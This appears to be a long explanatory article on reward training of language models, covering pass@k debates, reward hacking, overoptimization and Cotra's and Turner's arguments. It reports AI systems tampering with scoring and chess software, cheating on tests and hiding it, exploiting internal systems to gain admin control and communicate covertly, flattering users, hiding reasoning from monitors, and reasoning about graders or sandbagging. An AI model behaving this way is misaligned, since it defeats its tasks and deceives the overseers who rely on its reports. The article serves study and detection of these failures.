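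Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Among the hardest GSM8K problems each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found these were within its normal range.

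They concluded that reward training helps a model find its good solutions more often but does not give it new ways to reason. A model trained to imitate a stronger one, however, could solve problems that its base model could not.

Experiments with meaningless rewards gave the sceptics further support. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also raised accuracy. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model.

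Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping explains the gain from random rewards. When rewards are random, positive and negative advantages cancel out on average, so the model should learn nothing from the plain update rule. Clipping upsets this balance because it leaves more room for tokens that the model already prefers. This model often reasoned by writing out computer code, and its answers were more accurate when it did. Training made it write code more often. When they removed the effect of clipping, the gain largely disappeared.

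Random rewards did not help Llama or OLMo models in the same way, so the finding doesn't mean that rewards are irrelevant in general. But an improvement in a Qwen model is weak evidence that the reward taught it anything, unless the researchers also try a random reward. Hou, Ren, Shenfeld and their colleagues all relied heavily on Qwen models. Memorised test questions could also explain such improvements. Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH-500 questions from their opening words. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement.

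### The case for new ability

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained long enough. A 2025 project called ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but levelled off on others.

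A different reply uses tasks that combine skills. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then gave it reward training on problems that combined two of them. The model could then solve problems that chained more operations than any it had trained on. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the two-step problems didn't produce this ability. Because the operations were invented, the model can't have learned the combinations from the text it was first trained on. The tasks are artificial, though, and real problems rarely divide so neatly into skills the model has already been taught.

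The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which followed problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary reward training, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve more and more of the problems it could solve before. The total number of solvable problems could therefore fall even while the model learned to solve new ones. Training only on problems that were originally too hard raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

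However, a model can fail 256 times on a problem that it is able to solve. If its chance of success is 0.1% per attempt, it fails all 256 about 77% of the time. The base model could probably solve some of the "new" problems, but very rarely.

### What the 2026 retests found

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, applied a careful statistical test to the dispute. The test counts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Only one of the nine passed, narrowly, and it failed once Yang corrected for the number of tests.

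The limit on answer length also affected the results. If an answer runs past the limit, the software cuts it off and marks it wrong, which hurts the base model more because it writes longer answers. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the software cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers and 12.2% of its trained version's. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing at that limit, an uncertain one at 16,000 tokens and a clear one at 32,000.

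Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts. One of them was ProRL's, so longer training had not prevented the loss on this kind of problem. The other two, with 7 billion parameters, showed no clear loss at up to 128 attempts.

Training made most hard problems easier for the two small models, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model had solved, the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. Giving it the opening of a correct solution usually didn't help. Yang describes two AIME problems that the base model solved equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

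A few such failures can outweigh many improvements. For example, a model might have a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and training might raise one chance to 5% and lower the other to 0.01%. The average success rate for one attempt then rises from 1% to about 2.5%. But the chance of solving each problem within 256 attempts was 92% before training. After training, it is almost 100% for one problem and 2.5% for the other, so the average falls to about 51%.

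Yang's controlled runs provide the strongest evidence for the sceptics. All started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model and used 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained by imitation stayed ahead throughout. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found a similar but smaller net loss in an experiment with three runs per method. Ordinary GRPO training lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and added 5.4% that it couldn't.

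*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations instead of counting solutions. It found that reward training changed which outputs a model tended to produce but not how it represented arithmetic errors. This also supports the sceptics, although arithmetic errors are a narrow sample of what a model could learn.

Together, these studies show that reward training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model almost never solves, but can also make it lose the ability to solve others. The balance depends on the model, the problems and the length of training. Small models trained on mathematics have often solved far more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but slightly fewer when given many attempts.

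### Results that nobody could have copied

Part of the dispute is about what "already able" means. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking, training can never produce an answer that was impossible before. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network likewise gave some chance to every legal move, so it could have played a perfect game by luck, but nobody would say that it already knew how to play Go. It is reasonable to count a solution that turns up once in 100 attempts as existing ability, but not one that would turn up once in a trillion. Measuring pass@k with a few thousand attempts can't distinguish that rare solution from one with zero probability.

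Language models now also produce results that people hadn't found. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error ("OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts", October 2026). The model can't have copied proofs that nobody had written, so learning from human text evidently doesn't limit a model to answers people already have.

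The manuscripts don't show that reward training was the cause. A larger base model, better text to learn from or more computing time per problem could each have contributed. To find out, researchers would need to give the same problems to the same base model without its reward training, allow it as many attempts, and check the proofs in the same way. They would also need a version trained to imitate solutions that did not come from a reward-trained model. Such solutions are getting harder to find, because other models wrote so much of the material that models now imitate.

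## Finding and fixing an agent that games its reward

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the task's purpose. In the best-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points for power-ups along the course, and it learned to drive in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this case among several early examples that DeepMind researchers collected.

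The boat's reward was badly written. The game counted the points correctly, but the designers wanted the boat to finish races. The reward for the chemistry agent that called every tool it could had a similar flaw, because it took nothing off for useless calls.

In other cases the designers reward the right thing, but the grader misjudges whether the agent did it. Rogero describes a simulated claw whose task was to grab a ball while a person watched and judged. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked like a successful grab from the person's viewpoint.

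An agent can also interfere with the scoring, by changing the test, the record of the result or the program that compares the two. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and won no games by normal play. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

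Each problem needs a different fix. Designers have to rewrite a bad reward, improve an inaccurate grader, and move exposed scoring software out of the agent's reach.

A model gets no reward for its score in a test like Palisade's. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI-testing non-profit METR, treats cheating in such tests as evidence of habits that earned a reward during training.

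### Why a stronger learner finds more gaps

Training by reward searches for whatever scores well, and longer training finds rarer ways to do so. If one attempt in a million exploited a flaw in the grader, an agent would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw in 1,000 attempts, but a chance above 99% in the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero wrote during training. A single discovery can have a large effect, because GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare in its group.

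Choosing replies by score also favours those the grader has overrated. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. If a reply scores 2 points above average, then on average 1 point is true quality and the other is error. Selecting for higher scores still improves the replies, but quality rises only half as fast as the score. If huge errors are more common than superb replies, though, most of the highest scores are mistakes, and selecting for even higher scores brings true quality back down.

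A more capable agent can also find flaws that blind trial and error would miss. METR points out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented. A language model with access to files, by contrast, may be able to read the scoring program and find its weaknesses. METR found that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on METR's general software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

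Difficulty matters because honest work earns less reward on harder tasks. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time and an exploit works 50% of the time, training favours honest work. On a task where honest attempts succeed 2% of the time, the same exploit earns 25 times as much as honest work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. According to Rogero, a key finding was that models that behave well on the standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

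Stronger models don't always cheat more. Rogero cites a report by the programming software company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the same pattern, except in Claude models, and *SpecBench* (2026) found the reverse. A more capable model can find more exploits, but whether it uses them depends on what else its training rewarded.

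### When training pushes a reward model too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an OpenAI study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured how a learned grader fails. Human ratings at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained a language model on a smaller model's scores and tracked how both that model and the gold model scored its replies.

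The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. For training by reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets how fast the replies improve at first, and β sets how quickly the grader's errors catch up. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

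| Distance from the starting model (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 0 |

At a distance of 28, the model is no better than it was before training, even though its score from the grader used in training is the highest so far.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results before the decline. Penalizing the model for KL divergence did not raise the gold score it could reach at a given distance, so in this experiment the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance as a smaller one's, so a larger model does not necessarily exploit its grader sooner.

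The gold standard was a model too, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes that both graders shared. But in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall when people judged the summaries. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar decline in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The decline sometimes began before the model had finished its first pass through the training data.

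Using several reward models helps, because a reply that exploits one model's error may score poorly on the others. Coste and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that scoring cautiously across several models nearly eliminated the decline in quality when software picked the best of many replies. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that using several models reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because models trained on similar data share some errors.

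A harmless case from 2026 shows how such an error spreads. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Rogero says that models trained on its scores began to mention these creatures often. OpenAI then used some of their replies as examples for newer models, which learned to do the same by imitation.

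### How often current models cheat

In METR's 2025 tests, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across the general software tasks and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, every run eventually included cheating. People who attempted METR's tasks had a cash incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. The people did have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

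A year later, cheating made one model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It normally reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

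Long tasks seem especially vulnerable to cheating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. At least 16% of the successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

The UK AI Security Institute ran several models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcuts they took. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models also failed to report what they had done.

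The widest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, as TechCrunch reported at the time. Its reward-hacking test scores 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

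| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

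Rates of reward gaming from different testers are not comparable, because each used its own tasks and definition. A narrow definition can give very low rates. When NIST, the US standards agency, searched 40 cybersecurity tasks for cases where agents had found the solution online, it identified three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked.

Rogero cites a March 2026 report on Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and searched online for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. The research group Transluce examined records of real programming sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. It judged the behaviour flagrant or highly consequential in nearly 2% of the sessions.

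### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic used reinforcement learning from its production training to investigate whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also learns to behave badly more generally. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased the rates of deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human ratings removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested such a model only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

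Anthropic reduced the spread from cheating to other bad behavior by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model can still cheat, so developers can see which graders need repair.

A sentence in the prompt could matter because the update rule raises the probability of an action in a particular situation, and the prompt is part of that situation. If the prompt permits an action that would otherwise break the rules, the model can earn the same reward without breaking them, so training is less likely to strengthen rule-breaking elsewhere. This is only a plausible explanation, and Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why the method works.

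Inoculation prompting also has gaps. *Conditional Misalignment*, by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), warns that common remedies can hide misconduct that then appears only when certain contexts trigger it. Anthropic recommends inoculation prompting as one safeguard among several.

Faisal reports that a second Anthropic study, published in August 2026, also found that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. Both studies come from the same company, so they are weaker evidence than if an independent group had replicated the first.

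### Checking a training run

The first check is to compare the reward with a measure not used in training, such as accuracy on problems with known answers or people's comparisons of replies from early and late in the run. If the reward rises while that measure stays flat or falls, training should stop until someone finds out why. Verma advises looking at each component of the reward separately when this happens, then examining what the agent is doing.

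Next, someone has to read the attempts, starting with those that scored highest. METR looked for suspiciously good results on RE-Bench. In one, o3's program appeared to run almost infinitely fast because it returned an answer that the scoring software had already calculated and disrupted the timing. METR then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and scored poorly.

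Unusually high scores can't help identify cheating when every task is pass-or-fail, so for its general software tasks METR had another language model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, and a person had to review the flagged runs. On one set of runs by an older model, checking high scores turned up three real cases and the monitoring model found four, with two in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the likely total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six. Together they found five, so both probably missed one. This estimate is based on very few cases, but METR also concluded that it might be undercounting significantly.

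A model's written reasoning can reveal cheating more directly. OpenAI ran a METR classifier on o3's reasoning for 2,752 of METR's past queries, then sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones from the rest. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed cheating.

The next check is to hold back some of the tests. An agent that has fitted its program to the visible tests will often fail the hidden ones. Suppose an agent passes the visible tests on 80 problems out of 100 but the hidden tests on only 50. At least 30 solutions then need a closer look, though some may just contain ordinary bugs.

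Hidden tests are of limited help in catching hacks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared hidden tests, a model acting as judge and a check for edited test files on programming problems. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. A solution can also pass thorough tests and still defeat the purpose of the task. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that, on tasks where models had to make software faster, about 30% of solutions were hacks on average. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests stopped only about two in five hacks.

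Once someone has found an exploit, the grader needs repair. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses past incidents to compile a list of eight recurring flaws and a checklist for designers. The basic precautions are to keep answers and scoring software where the agent cannot read or change them, and to remove later versions of a program that contain the solution. The second precaution matters a good deal. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software repair test, and the model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

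METR recommends using a monitor to find the flaw in the scoring and then fixing it, rather than punishing the agent when the monitor catches it cheating. A penalty teaches the agent to avoid getting caught, which it can do either by working honestly or by cheating less visibly. In OpenAI experiments that METR and Rogero both cite, strong training against a monitor led models to hide their reasoning while they continued to cheat. However, Rogero also cites work by Qwen's developers in which penalising specific patterns during training reduced cheating without eliminating it.

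Instructions don't reliably fix the problem either. METR ran o3 20 times on one task with each of several prompts and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. The response contained one in 16 runs with the original prompt, 19 when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods that the designer probably intended, and 14 when it included "Please do not reward hack". METR also asked o3 about one such plan ten times, and each time o3 answered that the plan did not follow the user's intention.

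Repairing the grader does not undo what the agent has learned. For over two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited an internal software system during training, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. As Rogero recounts, OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company blocked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system, and they later attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. It is safer to return to a saved version of the agent from before the exploit first earned a reward.

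The repaired reward should also include side rewards, such as marks for neat formatting, only when the answer is correct. Otherwise, if all eight answers to a question are wrong but two of them earn 0.4 for presentation, GRPO reinforces those two exactly as strongly as it would two correct answers among six wrong ones. However, this restriction brings back the cold-start problem on hard questions.

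The last check is to retest the repaired agent with more runs and harder tasks. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when the test grew to 500. An agent that doesn't cheat in 100 runs could still have a true cheating rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a training run the size of R1-Zero's, a 3% rate would produce about 159,000 dishonest answers.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes retesting more reliable by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. It also covers exploits that the prompt's warnings do not mention, which matters because a designer cannot warn against a flaw that nobody has found.

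### Failures of human-directed training

A model can also learn the wrong thing from human examples, without any reward. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which models were trained on labelled chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia. The models partly learned to identify the hospital each scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and their accuracy fell on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. A model that imitates experts can also copy their mistakes. For example, a backgammon network trained this way would have copied the risky opening that most experts once played.

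Training on human ratings can reward flattery, because raters tend to like agreement and praise. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written reply that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one.

Training can greatly amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time when two replies are equally good. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score the agreeable reply log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55. A model that agreed half the time before training would then agree 98% of the time.

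In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

A model trained on human ratings can also hack its reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers within a time limit. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

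Users complain about flattery at least as often as about cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 9.1% of them as flattery, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody verified the reports, and people may not notice well-hidden cheating or flattery they enjoy, so these figures measure complaints rather than how often each failure happens. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for flattery, close to its 18.6% for cheating.

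Errors learned from examples can be harder to spot than cheating, because imitation produces no suspiciously high scores to investigate. Each failure leaves its own traces in the training record:

| Failure | What the record shows | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Badly written reward | Reward rises while an independent test stays flat or falls | Which part of the reward is rising |
| Reward model pushed too far | Its score keeps rising, but people's preference peaks and then falls | Human comparisons of early and late replies |
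| Interference with the scoring | Sudden jumps, perfect scores on very hard tasks or impossibly short running times | The highest-scoring attempts, and changes to files outside the task |
| Solutions fitted to the visible tests | The pass rate rises on visible tests but not on hidden ones | Solutions that pass only the visible tests |
| Flattery | Ratings rise, but accuracy falls when users state a wrong belief | The same questions with and without the user's opinion |
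| Copied error or shortcut | Training error falls smoothly, but accuracy drops on data from a new source | Examples from a source that the training data left out |

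## How far the comparison with graded students holds

An agent that passes the visible tests without solving the problem looks a lot like a pupil who has learned what earns marks and little else. People have compared machine training with schooling since before there were working programs to train, but for quite different purposes.

### Turing's pupil machine

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to write one with an adult's abilities. He compared the child's mind to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages.

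Part of the education would use rewards and punishments. Turing wanted a machine that would become less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment signal and more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward signal. This is close to Thorndike's law of effect, and Turing added that it did not assume the machine had feelings. He taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

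He also held that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching, because they carry little information. His example was a child learning "Casabianca", a 40-line poem that British schoolchildren used to recite, through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. If the poem has 250 words and the child must find each one in a list of 1,000, each word takes about ten yes-or-no questions. The whole poem would take about 2,500 questions, and about half of the answers would be blows.

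Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels of communication, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. Rewards and punishments would train the machine to obey orders in this language, after which the teacher would need far fewer of them. Developers of language models ended up with something similar, but in a different order. The model first learns language from text, so the prompt can state the task in words when reward training starts.

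Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that would "satisfy the teacher", or meet some other criterion. He did not discuss pupils who satisfy the teacher without learning the subject. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine, which makes this problem harder to notice.

### A warning, a puzzle and some career advice

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, uses the comparison as a warning. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she imagines a company that trains a powerful model called Alex on many kinds of task, largely with human ratings. She compares how well different learners understand whoever controls their rewards. A laboratory mouse understands almost nothing about the experiment it is in. A dog may grasp that stealing food is safer when nobody is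 looking, and schoolchildren can work out a lot about their teachers. Cotra expects Alex to understand more than these learners, like a university English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect essay marks.

Such a student can write what the professor wants to read. Cotra calls the equivalent in a model "playing the training game", and argues that training favours it, mainly because it scores higher when the raters are wrong. If the raters hold false beliefs about 20 questions in every 1,000, a model that always gives the true answer scores 980 points, while one that gives whatever answer the raters believe scores 1,000. With more careful raters, who are wrong on only five questions, the honest model scores 995. With perfect raters the two models tie, so even then the scores don't favour the honest one.

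Cotra accepts that students, employees and politicians play to their audience all the time without causing a catastrophe. She worries about what a model with this habit would do once people could no longer check its work or control its rewards. Her scenario assumes that a company races ahead with only basic precautions. She says she uses it to make the argument easier to follow, and that it is not how she mainly expects powerful AI to arrive.

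Michael Littman, who has worked on reinforcement learning since the 1980s, came to the subject through a problem familiar to students. He wanted to know how feedback at the end of a game could show what he should have done at the beginning. Scallan (2026) reports in *From teaching machines to teaching people* that he wrote a noughts-and-crosses program at college, before he knew that the field had a name. Littman thinks that a learner has to live with the consequences of its answers, and that reinforcement learning adds this to learning from examples. But he calls the amount of data that today's systems need "exhausting" and says they do not make the creative leaps that animals make.

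The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the comparison in reverse, from machines to people. His personal essay *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* describes school as imitation, which is a sensible way to start, and later life as learning from the results of one's own attempts. After leaving school, Wei kept studying how successful people worked and trying to copy them. He decided that he would never surpass them that way, because they were using strengths he did not have. He did better by relying on his own habits, such as spending days reading through a dataset. His evidence about how people learn comes from his own career.

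Wei compares school to training by imitation rather than by reward, and the comparison has some merit. Most of a school day consists of explanations, worked examples and reading, which are closer to training on text prediction and demonstrations. Only graded work resembles training by reward, because the student makes an attempt and somebody scores it.

### What marks and rewards have in common

A teacher cannot observe understanding directly, so an exam samples it with a few questions. A reward also stands in for something the designer cannot measure directly. In both cases, the learner can raise the score without improving at what it is meant to measure. For example, a pupil can memorise model essays on the likeliest topics, and an agent can hard-code the answers that the visible tests expect. The standard remedy for both is to set questions the learner has not seen.

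Rewards and grades often arrive late and carry little information. A five-level letter grade carries at most 2.3 bits, not much more than a pass or fail. Like Littman's program, a student who gets an essay back with a C and no comments has a result but no explanation of which decisions caused it. The student can reread the essay, compare it with a friend's or ask the teacher, but the simplest training methods offer nothing similar.

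A model makes up for this by receiving far more grades. A pupil who gets five grades a week, 40 weeks a year, for 12 years receives 2,400. R1-Zero received scores on about 5.3 million answers during training, about 2,200 times as many. Nobody could teach a child this way, for the reason Turing gave.

The learner also adapts to the marker. Students pick up which arguments a professor likes, sometimes without noticing, and models trained on human ratings drift towards flattery. Both can happen without any plan to deceive, as long as the marker consistently scores one kind of answer slightly higher. The comparison also holds for relative marking, partial credit and penalties for guessing, because these are arithmetic rules that affect which answers are worth giving in both settings.

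A school grade gives the student feedback and also shows universities and employers what the student can do. AI developers separate these two functions. They use rewards to change the model during training, and the rewards usually stay within the training software. To inform other people, they test the model after training, which doesn't change it. A final exam whose results come out after the student has left school is therefore closer to one of these tests than to a reward.

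### The reward arrives after the act

The comparison is weakest on what the learner wants. A student knows before an exam that somebody will mark it and may care about the mark, so the grade can influence the work in advance. In the update rule, the reward affects only how the parameters change after the attempt is over, and the training software does not normally show the model its reward. A closer human equivalent would be a student who might not know the essays were being marked, and whose brain a surgeon adjusted during sleep to strengthen the habits behind the good ones.

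Alex Turner, an AI researcher with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, used this point in an influential 2022 argument against the common assumption that a system trained by reward will end up wanting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements as it works, so the updates strengthen the computations that connect them. If the robot later discovers that the button causes the updates, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because its training hasn't strengthened any computations about buttons.

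Turner rejected the obvious objection that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that pursue reward. By the same reasoning, people would organise their lives around leaving descendants, because evolution selected them for that, but most do not. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the exit of every training maze is red, each reward strengthens going to red things as much as it strengthens reaching exits.

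He also did not think the mathematical guarantees help. Some theorems show that a learning algorithm will reach the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries every action often enough. People do not try every drug to find out how rewarding it is, and a capable agent need not try every action either.

Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a much wider range of algorithms. Their disagreement prompted a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which asked for proofs or experiments. AlphaGo Zero shows why the type of algorithm matters. Its search compares moves by their predicted results, so it explicitly selects moves for winning. But the search covers only positions on a Go board, so it could not find a plan to alter the record of who won.

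A second, stronger reply concerns Turner's assumption that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. This is reasonable for a robot that starts from random parameters, but wrong for a language model, which has been trained on text about exams, graders and reinforcement learning before its first reward. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still rejects the idea that reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning.

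Cotra's argument also holds up against much of his criticism, because it concerns Alex's behaviour and does not require Alex to value reward for its own sake. A model with a different goal could still work out what scores well and do it, and training would favour that strategy whatever the goal.

Nobody can tell who is right from the rewards alone. A robot that cares about clean floors and one that does whatever gets the button pressed both put the rubbish in the bin, get a reward of 1, and receive an update of the same size. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the model's reasoning or find a case where the two would act differently.

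### Models that reason about their graders

The most detailed record of such reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3. For OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined versions of the model saved during reward training, before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's story. For example, a model asked by a fictional company to edit its logs might reason about how the test's designers will score its reply.

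This kind of reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both ability and conduct. In the tests of conduct, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no tasks of that kind. In the log-editing test, more of the reasoning concerned oversight while its length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

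The reasoning also depended on what was at stake. In one version of the test, the model read that scoring above a certain level would stop its developers from releasing it, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Over training, the model mentioned being tested more often in this version, but not in the version where a low score would block its release.

Later training changed the picture unevenly:

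| Test | Reasoning about oversight, late in reward training | In the released o3 | Misconduct, late in reward training | In the released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Answering badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
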